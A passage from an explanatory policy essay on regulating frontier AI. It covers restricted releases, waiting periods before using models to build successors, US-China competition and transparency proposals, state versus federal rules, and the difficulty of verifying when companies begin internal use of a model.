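Patel would let companies release a restricted version, as Anthropic does by selling Claude Fable with stricter safeguards than Mythos. He also suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to get ahead while American companies waited. The public then couldn't directly test the ability that matters most for the research feedback loop, so independent evaluators would still need access to the unrestricted version.

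Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, even if that model refuses to do AI research. If every company had to release its models, the leading companies would all give up some secrecy, but the one furthest ahead would lose the most. A company that expected to lead would therefore have the strongest reason to oppose the rule.

### Enforcement across borders

A waiting period in one country could help companies in another. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months on hacking tasks. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock found would erase nearly two thirds of that lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models came out later.

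Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement necessary. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

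The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more ambitious agreement in which the United States and China would open nearly all of their AI research to each other. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone would be able to see whatever any AI researcher could see. Neither country could then easily build a secret lead, but both governments and their companies would have to give up far more secrecy than any current law requires.

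Rules can also vary by state within the United States. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. State rules can still leave gaps. New York's law, for example, applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

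Even a national regulator would struggle to enforce a waiting period from outside. Anyone can check when a company released a model, but only the company's records can show when it started using the model to build the next one. The company would also have a say in when training ended and whether the new model was advanced enough to count. An evaluator with access to those records could catch a company that broke the rule, but only if the company couldn't withdraw that access or stop the evaluator from reporting its findings.
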